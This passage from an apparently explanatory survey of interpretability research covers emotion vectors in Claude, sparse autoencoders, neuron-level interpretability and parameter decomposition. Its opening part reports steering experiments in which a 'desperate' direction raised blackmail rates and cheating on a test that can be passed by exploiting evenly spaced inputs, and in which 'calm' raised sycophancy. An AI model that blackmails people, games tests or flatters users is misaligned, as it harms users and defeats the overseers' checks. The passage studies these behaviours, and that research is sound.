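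The second test is a set of seven programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. One task is to write a function that adds up a list of numbers faster than Python can. The lists used to check the function happen to have evenly spaced entries, so the model can cheat by checking a few entries and applying a formula that gives wrong answers for other lists. This is reward hacking, which means passing a test in a way that defeats its purpose.

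| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across all seven tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% when the team subtracted "desperate" at strength 0.1 to about 70% when they added it at the same strength. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% to about 10% over the same range. These strengths are much lower than those in the preference experiment, and the transcripts remain coherent enough to show the model planning.

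The emotion did not always show in the text. In a transcript of the list task with the "desperate" direction added, the model cheated in ordinary, composed language that showed no sign of desperation. With "calm" subtracted, it wrote "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT" and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat.

Other vectors had effects that their names would not have predicted. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, the model angrily exposed the affair to the whole company instead of using it as leverage, and this did not count as blackmail. Subtracting "calm" at 0.1 often had the same result. The blackmail rate alone would therefore make some of the worst behaviour look like an improvement.

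Adding "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion is not enough to cause it. Subtracting "nervous" increased it, apparently because the model had fewer moral reservations. Calm is not always beneficial. On a test of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, adding "calm", "happy" or "loving" made the model more sycophantic, and subtracting them made it harsher.

These experiments show that the vectors can change the model's behaviour. They are weaker evidence that desperation is why the unsteered model blackmails in 22% of runs. Subtracting the "desperate" vector brought the rate to zero, but subtracting a fixed amount can push the model into an opposite state instead of just removing the desperation. The team also compared six versions of the prompt, with 50 runs each, and found that "desperate" tended to be more active on the versions that produced more blackmail.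 That fits the explanation, but six prompts is a small sample, and the prompts also differed in other ways.

### Were there random-direction controls?

Adding any large vector might disrupt a model enough to change its behaviour, so the usual control is to add random vectors of the same length. The text of Sofroniew and colleagues' paper describes no such control for its steering experiments.

Other results in the paper partly make up for this. Adding and subtracting "desperate" had opposite effects, whereas general disruption would more likely have pushed behaviour the same way both times. "Happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, and the emotion deflection vectors had little or no effect on it, so adding just any vector does not make the model blackmail people. But all of these comparison vectors came from emotional text, so we can't tell from them how much a typical direction would change the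 results.

That change can be large. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model, with 100 matched random seeds per condition. A random direction lowered the rate of the outcome studied by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The intended direction had a much larger effect, raising the rate by 23.7 and 33.9 points relative to the random one. The paper notes that a single random direction is a limited control, since another might behave differently.

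In *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026), random vectors had no effect. They left one rating of the text at about 3.22, while an analogy vector of the same length raised it to 3.94. The study also checked that the analogy vector was not just making the text simpler, and that subtracting it reduced the use of analogies. The effects of "desperate" are probably too large to be due to chance, but without a random-vector control we can't tell how much of the change from 22% to 72% is specific to desperation.

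### Whose emotion, and for how long

The "desperate" vector can be active for different characters, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that Claude is in a desperate mood. In one blackmail transcript, the score rose sharply while the model was reading an executive's plea to keep his affair secret, and it was high again later, when the assistant was planning the blackmail.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with eight messages in which the user's emotion differs from the one a good reply would express. Scores at the end of the user's message barely correlated with scores at the colon before the reply (r = 0.11). Scores at the colon predicted the reply's emotional content better (r = 0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). They also used texts in which one person was calm and another was not. When a word such as "her" referred back to the calm person, the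 "calm" vector became active again in the later layers.

The vectors therefore mark the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words, whoever it belongs to. This makes sense because training rewards a model for predicting the next token, and the most useful emotion for that is usually the one affecting the next few words. The model also doesn't need to represent a character's mood at every token, because attention can retrieve it from earlier text when it becomes relevant again.

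The team looked for a lasting mood, but the classifier described in the previous section failed on natural documents, where its scores were very low. Testing it on held-out dialogues, where it did well, could not have exposed the problem, because those dialogues came from the same prompts as the training dialogues and shared their quirks. The story-based vectors do better on natural documents, at least in Gemma. Hollowell found that all 171 scored higher on their own stories than on ordinary text, by a median of about two standard deviations, although we should expect some advantage on the stories that produced them.

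The classifier's failure does not prove that Claude has no lasting representation of mood. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that such a representation could be something other than a straight direction, or could exist only in the information that attention stores about earlier tokens. Their steering experiments can't settle this either, because any persistence came from the researchers adding the vector throughout the run.

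### Does this amount to emotion?

The team says that Claude has "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. It says these "do not imply that LLMs have any subjective experience of emotions". In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust compares this use of "emotion" to the word "memory", which can refer to the experience of remembering or to a laptop's ability to store and retrieve information. Rust thinks a different word would avoid confusion, but admits that good alternatives are hard to find.

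The psychologists Amit Goldenberg and James Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the findings fall short even of functional emotion. They base this on what emotions do, not on the absence of a body or of conscious feeling. In their view, the two core functions of emotions are to interpret a situation in light of its context and to reorganise how the whole system processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions about threats and affects what a person remembers, and these changes last throughout the episode.

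They accept that Claude detects emotional significance flexibly, but a single stable "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of a concept than an emotional process, because brain-imaging studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. The extraction method adds to this doubt because it averages activations over 1,200 stories per emotion, so it would return one vector even if the model represented fear differently in each story.

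On reorganisation, Goldenberg and Gross say that Claude's attention does not narrow and that its processing does not change in any sustained way, because every pass through the network has the same fixed structure. The claim about attention goes further than the evidence. What an attention head attends to depends on the activations, so an emotion vector could narrow attention even though the structure is fixed. The experiments they discuss did not measure whether it does. Their claim about sustained change is better supported, since the vectors follow the text from moment to moment. Sofroniew and colleagues anticipate this point and reply that a system that can look back at its earlier text may not need a persistent state to behave consistently.

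Goldenberg and Gross say they would change their minds if experiments showed that emotion-like representations produce sustained changes in attention, processing speed and the kinds of response the system gives. Until someone runs such experiments, *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) seems right to make the more modest claim that the evidence concerns "emotion concepts, not complete artificial emotions". The label "desperate" can be accurate as the name of an emotion concept whichever side is right about emotion.

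### A checklist for any named direction

The same checks apply to a direction for sarcasm, deception or any other concept.

1. Choose the layer, the token position and the scoring rule before looking at the results.
2. Run the direction on text from a different source than the extraction data. Read whole passages, including some with middling scores, and compare them with the results for random directions.
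3. Find out how well word embeddings alone would do on the same test.
4. Change the meaning while keeping the words nearly the same, for instance with a number, a negation or a different earlier sentence.
5. Look for cases that separate the concept from its closest rivals, such as fear without danger and danger without fear.
6. Add and subtract the direction at several strengths, and note where the model stops understanding the input or writing coherently.
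7. Repeat the steering with many random directions of the same length, and with directions for related concepts.
8. Judge the effect by the model's output. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* includes the rise in the steered vector's own score among its measures of success, but adding a vector raises that score almost automatically.
9. Read the outputs as well as counting them, especially where the rate of the target behaviour falls.
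10. Narrow the label to what the tests support. "Emotion relevant to the next words" is a less exciting name than "mood", but it fits the evidence better.

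## Splitting activations into features that have no names yet

The method for emotion vectors can only find emotions on its word list. A model may also represent properties that nobody would think to list, so researchers need a way to find candidate parts using only the activations and name them afterwards. Most use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the dictionary-learning networks introduced in the first section.

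### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths f, and its decoder turns f back into an approximation of x, written x̂. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, give the two steps and the training loss as

f = φ(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λR(f)

Each row of the matrix W_e detects one feature, and the matching column of W_d is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The vectors b_e and b_d are learned constants. The function φ sets most strengths to zero. One common choice, ReLU, zeroes negative values, and another, TopK, keeps only the k largest. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λR, where R is a penalty on the strengths, often their sum (the L1 penalty), and λ is a number the researcher chooses. Training adjusts the matrices to lower the loss over millions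 of activations. The researcher then has a list of directions to label, usually with a language model's help.

Without pressure towards sparsity, an SAE could learn meaningless directions. For example, it could rebuild every activation perfectly with two features per axis, one for positive values and one for negative.

A higher λ or a lower k leaves fewer active features to read on each token but makes the reconstruction worse. The L1 penalty also shrinks the features' strengths. If only one feature is active, its true strength is 2 and λ is 1, the loss is (2 − f)² + f, where f is the strength the SAE gives it. This is lowest at f = 1.5. TopK doesn't penalise the size of the strengths, so it avoids this shrinkage.

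The other main setting is the dictionary size, or number of features. A larger dictionary has room for rarer concepts but tends to split broad concepts into narrow ones. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) used four times as many features as the residual stream has dimensions and let 64 be active at a time. For GPT-2, whose stream has 768 dimensions, that makes 3,072 features. Jin and colleagues tested dictionaries of 65,536 features.

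### Interference with three features in a plane

Take three features whose unit directions sit 120 degrees apart, like the three colours in the first section:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder takes the dot product of the activation with each direction and replaces negative results with zero. For the activation (2, 0), the dot products are 2, −1 and −1, so the encoder outputs a strength of 2 for the first feature and zero for the others. The decoder then returns 2d₁ = (2, 0), which equals the original activation.

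If the first two features are both active at strength 1, their sum is (0.5, 0.87), and the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The encoder outputs half of each feature's true strength, so the decoder returns half the activation. This happens because the features interfere with each other. Since d₁ · d₂ = −0.5, each feature lowers the other's dot product by 0.5.

Better encoder weights can't fix this. To read the first feature correctly whatever else is active, the encoder would need weights whose dot product is 1 with d₁ and 0 with both d₂ and d₃. But the three directions add up to zero, so the three dot products must also add up to zero, not 1. A slower method that searched for the sparsest combination of non-negative strengths would find the right answer, 1 and 1, so the activation does contain the information that a one-step encoder can't extract.

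In real models the directions are much closer to perpendicular, so any two features interfere less. But dozens can be active at once, and the interference adds up. A low reading on a feature may mean the concept is only weakly present, or that other features are masking it.

### Transcoders

A transcoder has the same kind of encoder and decoder as an SAE, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input (nuppal, 2026). An SAE feature therefore describes what is present at one point in the model, while a transcoder feature connects a pattern that the MLP reads to a vector that it writes, which lets researchers trace how one feature leads to another. *Tracing Feature Circuits* replaces every MLP and attention block in GPT-2 with transcoders, using separate designs for attention because it mixes information between token positions.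 The drawback is that researchers are then studying the replacement, which might compute the same output in a different way from the original block.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting breaks a broad concept into narrow pieces. In an example from Jin and colleagues, "mathematics" becomes separate features for algebra, geometry and so on. Each piece can have an accurate label, but no feature in the dictionary represents the broader concept. If the model uses that broader concept, ablating "algebra" would remove only a fragment of it.

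Absorption is harder to notice. A feature labelled "starts with S" may not activate on "short", because a feature for that word activates instead. The correct label would be "starts with S, except for short", but nobody would guess the exception from the feature's top examples, because "short" never appears among them. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work that found absorption in hundreds of SAEs.

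The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose a batch has eleven tokens that start with S, and the activation for each contains the S direction at strength 3. One of them, "short", also has a meaning of its own, at strength 4 in a perpendicular direction. If the SAE uses one feature for S and another for the meaning, the L1 penalty is 11 × 3 + 4 = 37. If it instead gives "short" a single feature along the combined direction, that feature has strength √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the penalty falls to 10 × 3 + 5 = 35 with equally good reconstruction. TopK has the same bias, because the combined feature takes one of the k places instead of two. Jin and colleagues prove that both objectives favour splitting and absorption whenever the reconstruction is equally good.

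Their remedy is a penalty computed over the whole batch. For each pair of features with similar directions, it squares each feature's strengths, sums the squares and takes the square root, then adds the two results. In the example, this gives √99 + 4 = 13.95 for the correct dictionary and √90 + 5 = 14.49 for the one with absorption, so the correct dictionary now has the lower penalty. This reversal is guaranteed only under a condition on how strong the shared concept is compared with the rest, which held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs that the team checked. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality. Parameter decomposition, the subject of the next section, is meant to avoid splitting by taking its parts from the weights instead.

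### What the dictionary leaves out

No feature accounts for the difference between x and x̂, so no label describes it. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model predict text no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

The usual quality score, the share of variance explained, can hide this error. Delisle and Tan found that in the middle layers of the models they studied, 70 to 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction. This variance comes from a few enormous activation values that help control attention and can be much the same whatever the text is about. An SAE that reconstructed only this direction could score as high as 99.9%. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that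 direction unexplained. Published SAEs can be much less affected. In Google's Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was only about twice the overall figure.

### Different training runs, different features

An SAE's training starts from random numbers, and changing them changes the features it learns. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from Llama-3-8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

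In seven of the ten models that Delisle and Tan tested, the 50 most important features recurred less often than the dictionary's features as a whole. They ranked features by how much the model's predictions worsened without them, and counted a feature as recurring if the other dictionary had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The two Gemma 2 models didn't show this pattern, and most of their top 50 recurred.

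The dominant direction is again the cause. A group of features that each point partly along it can combine to rebuild it in many ways, provided their other components cancel out. Removing one of these features upsets the cancellation and damages the predictions, so the feature looks important, but a label for it would describe an accident of the training run.

When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction from the activations before training, 73 to 99.5% of the top 50 features recurred in the affected models. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK also raised the figure in GPT-2, from 6.4% to 94.9%. But even with the dominant direction removed, only 44 to 68% of each whole dictionary recurred. A researcher who labels an entire dictionary can therefore expect a large share of its features to be different if it is trained again.

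Every SAE also assumes that features combine by addition. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained two steering vectors that each steered a model towards a different task. Their sum steered it towards a third, unrelated task. Hewitt trained the vectors to do this, so we can't infer from the result how often ordinary features behave the same way. But it means that accurate labels for two features may not be enough to predict what the model does when both are active.

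### The late-2026 case for neurons

Absorption, residual error and unstable dictionaries come from the added network rather than from the model itself. Neurons have none of these problems, and they are the same for every researcher who studies the model. Researchers had moved away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread much of the evidence. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, had earlier helped establish the case against neurons.

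That case rested partly on low scores for neurons. In 2023, a rater at Anthropic scored neurons in a small one-layer model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron got 0. The same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gave more mixed evidence, with clear examples in real language models of both single-meaning neurons and superposition.

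Cammarata's best evidence comes from image models. InceptionV1, an early image model, had a famous neuron that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both. InceptionV1 also had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained the model on the same data and at the same size, but with later architectural improvements, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

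He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition caused polysemanticity, the smaller networks should have packed more unrelated things into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. An older result also suggests that architecture matters. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)* describes a change to a language model's MLP layers that raised the share of neurons for which people could quickly find a clear hypothesis from 35% to 60%. However, the change may have hidden some other features.

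Cammarata's figures for language models come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. In this model a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the audit counted each sign, or "pole", separately. About 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

Cammarata explains most of the apparent mixtures as "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and extends to neighbouring ones. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

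The 90% is not directly comparable with the scores from 2023, which came from other models, tools and standards. Counting poles also makes the result look better, because a neuron with unrelated positive and negative meanings becomes two clean poles. Cammarata says the figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". This matters for labels because, although the "iy" neuron's history explains its mixture, a label that leaves out "do it yourself" will still fail to predict when the neuron is active.

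Cammarata and other Goodfire researchers followed the essay with more systematic measurements in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLP blocks called experts. When the team switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations on each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one role with far more influence than the rest. Labels could predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which makes the task fairly easy. The team accepts that some neurons are polysemantic.

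### What a neuron writes

The Anthropic Fellows study *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) approached polysemanticity by looking at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. It included the output because a neuron's output weights are the same whatever activates it.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both on a question about a password-cracking tool and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to say "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. The neuron looks polysemantic if you compare only the inputs, which seem unrelated. The existing automated label described only when the neuron was active and didn't mention John.

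Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This does not mean that 99% of neurons respond to only one kind of input. The "John" neuron counts in favour of neurons on their measure, although its top examples alone would still confuse a reader.

The study also answers two other objections. One is that a vector's meaning changes from layer to layer, which would make neurons in different layers hard to compare. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The other objection is that facts are spread over many neurons. The study confirms that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

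Much of this depends on the J-lens, which translates a neuron's output vector into words by averaging its effect on later layers over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and they describe a corrected version. A misleading readout could make a neuron's contribution look simpler or stranger than it is.

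### Replies to the neuron revival

*Media Monitor* reports several sceptical reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata agrees that the work is not a full solution and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

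Combinations of neurons could matter even without superposition. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features along the perpendicular directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The layer has room for both features, so neither is in superposition, but the first neuron responds equally to each. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this as one of three ways a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. So Cammarata's evidence against superposition doesn't by itself establish that neurons are the right parts to label. In AlexNet, another early image model, *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations than neurons.

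The most detailed reply tests the Goodfire team's sparsity figures on other models. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. For comparison, SAEs with 64 active features at each of 60 layers would give a researcher 3,840 features to read per token, though they would probably worsen the model's predictions much more.

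The router may also partly explain the clean neurons. An expert processes only the tokens that the router sends it, so its neurons can look selective because the router has already sorted the text. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the router. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on the model that Goodfire used.

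These results suggest that explaining a whole model would take a lot of resources, but they don't refute the claim that a single neuron usually has a role that can be described. As inneratom-ai acknowledges, researchers at the non-profit Transluce had already shown in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful to the model.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two camps, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream has a greater need for compression. This is plausible, since an MLP layer usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. If Linsefors is right, neurons are natural parts to label inside the MLPs, but researchers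 still need learned directions for the stream.

### Choosing between neurons and learned features

Neurons take no effort to extract, and a label for one stays valid for anyone who uses the same model. They are also useful without training. Shone and Dunlap found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. But neurons cover only the MLP layers, a single fact can involve many of them, and researchers can't choose a coarser or finer set.

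An SAE offers that choice, works on the residual stream as well, and gives a much shorter list of active parts for each token. But the researcher has to train it, and the list leaves out some of the activation. Transcoders also show what the MLP computes, but the researcher is then studying an approximation of the MLP.

The connections between parts are hard to read whether the parts are neurons or features. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) point out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfect features would have to pass information through a residual stream with too few dimensions to keep them all separate. Two features that are never active together can therefore appear to have a strong connection. Neurons use the same stream, so they should have the same problem.

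A researcher who picks neurons should examine what each one writes to the residual stream as well as what activates it, and label its positive and negative activations separately. With an SAE, it is worth training at least two dictionaries and being wary of any feature that appears in only one. The researcher should also look for inputs that fit a label but don't activate the feature, because absorption hides these cases.

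## Splitting the parameters themselves into components

The labels discussed so far describe activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, published by Goodfire in May 2026, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues instead divide up the weights, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). They aim to find parts of the model's machinery that a researcher can label, trace and edit directly.

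### Rank-one pieces

A weight matrix turns one vector into another. The simplest kind, a rank-one matrix, has a read direction v and a write direction u. Given an input x, it measures how strongly v is present and outputs that much of u:

output = (v · x) u

VPD approximates each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents. The sum can have more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so it can represent mechanisms in superposition.

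A matrix W that sends (1, 0) to (2, 0) and (0, 1) to (0, 3) is the sum of two rank-one pieces. Piece A has v = (1, 0) and u = (2, 0), so it doubles the first number and ignores the second. Piece B has v = (0, 1) and u = (0, 3), so it triples the second number and ignores the first. On the input (1, 0), B outputs zero, so removing it would not change the result.

W can be written as a sum in infinitely many other ways, just as 5 is 2 + 3 but also 9 − 4. VPD therefore looks for subcomponents that meet four requirements. They must add up to the original weights. The model should need as few of them as possible on any one input. Removing the subcomponents it doesn't need on that input, wholly or partly and in any combination, should leave the output unchanged. Each subcomponent should also be as simple as possible.

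### Why every combination has to work

Suppose someone adds two spurious pieces to the example. P sends (1, 0) to (0, 5) and ignores the second number, and N is its exact negative. The four pieces still add up to W, because P and N cancel. On the input (1, 0), the output depends on which pieces remain:

| Pieces kept | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B, P and N | (2, 0) |
| A alone | (2, 0) |
| A and P | (2, 5) |
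| A and N | (2, −5) |

Removing B, P and N all at once would leave the output unchanged, which would suggest that the model doesn't need P or N on this input. But removing only one of the pair changes the output. VPD therefore counts both as needed, so the padded decomposition uses three pieces on (1, 0) where A alone would be enough. Training favours decompositions that need fewer pieces, so it favours dropping the pair.

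The same rule discourages memorisation. W sends (1, 1) to (2, 3), which takes both A and B. A decomposition could add a piece C that produces (2, 3) from (1, 1) by itself, so that only one piece appears to be needed on that input. But if A and B were unneeded there, leaving them switched on would not change the output, and it doubles it to (4, 6). Without the rule, a decomposition could contain one made-up piece for every training example. It would reproduce the model's outputs perfectly but contain no information about how the model computes them.

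### How the training works

VPD trains a second network alongside the subcomponents to predict each subcomponent's causal importance g, between 0 and 1, at every token. A value of 1 means that the model needs the subcomponent in full at that token, and 0 means that weakening it by any amount should be harmless. The second network is a transformer that takes as input the activations entering all the decomposed matrices.

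The training procedure then multiplies each subcomponent by a mask, a number between its importance g and 1. On the input (1, 0), A has an importance of 1, so its mask must be 1. B has an importance of 0, so its mask can be anything from 0 to 1. The procedure runs the model with the masked weights and compares its next-token probabilities with the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

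Trying every combination of masks would take far too many runs, so Bushnaq and colleagues sample some masks at random and choose others with an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts the masks to make the error as large as possible. If P and N both had an importance of 0, random masks would produce an error of 5 × (P's mask − N's mask), which has an average size of about 1.7. The adversary would set one mask to 1 and the other to 0, producing an error of size 5. The random masks are still useful because they stop the training from stalling early on and from concentrating only on the worst cases.

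The loss includes a penalty on the importances, each raised to a power p, to keep the number of needed subcomponents low. The power falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At p = 2, an importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the penalty, which makes the early optimisation easier. At p = 0.4 it adds about 0.40, so reducing it to zero lowers the penalty much more.

A rank-one subcomponent can still do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. The team saw signs of this in some decompositions, where the job depended on whether v · x was strongly positive or strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. A further penalty therefore falls more heavily on subcomponents that are important on many tokens. If a subcomponent is fully important on s tokens in a batch, its penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). A subcomponent that does two jobs on four tokens each has s = 8 and a penalty of about 25.4.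 Splitting it into two subcomponents with s = 4 each reduces the total to about 18.6.

The subcomponents rarely add up exactly to the original matrix. VPD treats the remainder, Δ, as an extra piece that should never be necessary, and another penalty keeps it small. The complete loss adds these penalties to the errors under random and adversarial masks. The team does not claim that this is the best set of penalties and has no general measure of how simple a piece of computation is.

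### From subcomponents to components

A subcomponent belongs to a single matrix, but a mechanism may use several matrices. The team therefore groups subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens into full parameter components. Its clustering algorithm searches for the grouping that gives the shortest description of which parts the model uses. One component responds to opening angle brackets and includes subcomponents from attention in both layer 1 and layer 2.

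The algorithm compares importances only at the same token position, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts work at different positions, as often happens in attention. The team did little to tune the setting that trades the number of components against their complexity. They rarely used the clusters in their own analysis, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own.

### Two earlier methods

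VPD builds on two methods from 2025. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) traces the approach to attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which split a network into a sum of components that each did one job. Each APD component was a full vector in parameter space, so it took as much memory as the whole network, and the method was practical only for toy models. Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) replaced these vectors with rank-one pieces and used a trained importance network with random ablations. VPD added the adversary and the penalty on frequent use, and was the first of the three to decompose a whole language model.

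### Results on a 67-million-parameter model

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer transformer that they had trained on the Pile, a large text collection. They decomposed only the 24 weight matrices outside the embeddings, which contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents but used 9,972. On average, 205 had an importance above zero at each token position.

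The 205 subcomponents only roughly reproduce the model. The table shows the model's average prediction loss with different sets of subcomponents kept and Δ removed. It also shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Share of original training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
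| All, with the unneeded ones randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with an importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |

The subcomponents together therefore reproduce the model well, but the short list for each token performs only as well as the model did about an eighth of the way through training. The team cites an SAE with 16 million features that replaced just one layer of GPT-4, yet reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. This comparison is approximate because the two models may have used their training compute with different efficiency.

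The team also compared VPD with transcoders, including cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to several later layers. When each method used its standard training objective, VPD gave better predictions for a given number of active parts. But transcoders normally learn to match each layer's activations, while VPD learns to match the model's final output. When the team trained the methods on the same objectives, VPD was no longer clearly better, though it held up better when the test differed from the training objective.

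On intruder detection, in which a language model looks for the one example that doesn't belong, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as standard transcoder features and better than features from transcoders trained on the final output. They did so only when the team ignored importances below 0.1, and their scores were much lower with these weak cases included. The team argues that the weak cases hardly matter, since dropping them raises the loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. That is a reasonable defence of the decomposition, but a label may still not fit the inputs on which a subcomponent is slightly important.

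VPD also showed little sign of feature splitting. When the team varied the available capacity from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The transcoders used nearly all their extra features.

### Attention that spans several heads

An attention layer's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws information from, and its value and output matrices copy that information. Attention layers have been hard to decompose because several heads can perform one function together. VPD's subcomponents can span all the heads in a layer.

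The attention score between a token t and an earlier token s is a sum of contributions from pairs of query and key subcomponents. If we leave out an adjustment for the distance between the tokens, each pair contributes

(v_q · x_t) × (u_q · u_k) × (v_k · x_s)

Here x_t and x_s are the activations at the two tokens, and q and k mark the query and key subcomponents. The product is large only if both subcomponents respond to their tokens. In layer 1, for example, one query subcomponent responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", and one key subcomponent responds to "it". If the verb gives a reading of 3, "it" gives a reading of 2, and u_q · u_k is 1.5, the pair adds 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 9 to the score. If "she" comes before the verb instead and the key reading is 0, the pair adds nothing.

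This explains why the query subcomponent is strongly active on "is" in both "it is" and "she is" but is usually important only in "it is". A subcomponent's label should therefore make clear whether it describes when the subcomponent is active or when it is important.

Another pair of subcomponents in layer 1 makes the model attend to recent tokens. Both are important on more than 96% of tokens, so VPD found a mechanism that is nearly always on despite its penalty on frequent use. One head in this layer is a typical "previous token head", but the pair has substantial weight in other heads too. Removing the pair's contribution destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them moderately or strongly, so labelling only the one head would have missed much of the mechanism.

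### The princess who lost her crown

On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The online edition of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* looks for the subcomponents responsible for this prediction. A search that tested each candidate set with random and adversarial masks kept 150 subcomponents. A simpler search, which checked only that the kept subcomponents could produce "her" with the rest removed, kept six.

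| Probability of "her" | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| The rest removed | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| The rest randomly weakened | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| The rest weakened by the adversary | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents make an attractive explanation. Four form a path that carries information about femaleness from "princess" to "lost" through the attention in layer 3. The other two, in the layer 2 MLP, respond to "lost" and make object pronouns more likely. Deleting one of the four from the full model changed the model's top prediction to "his", so the path matters.

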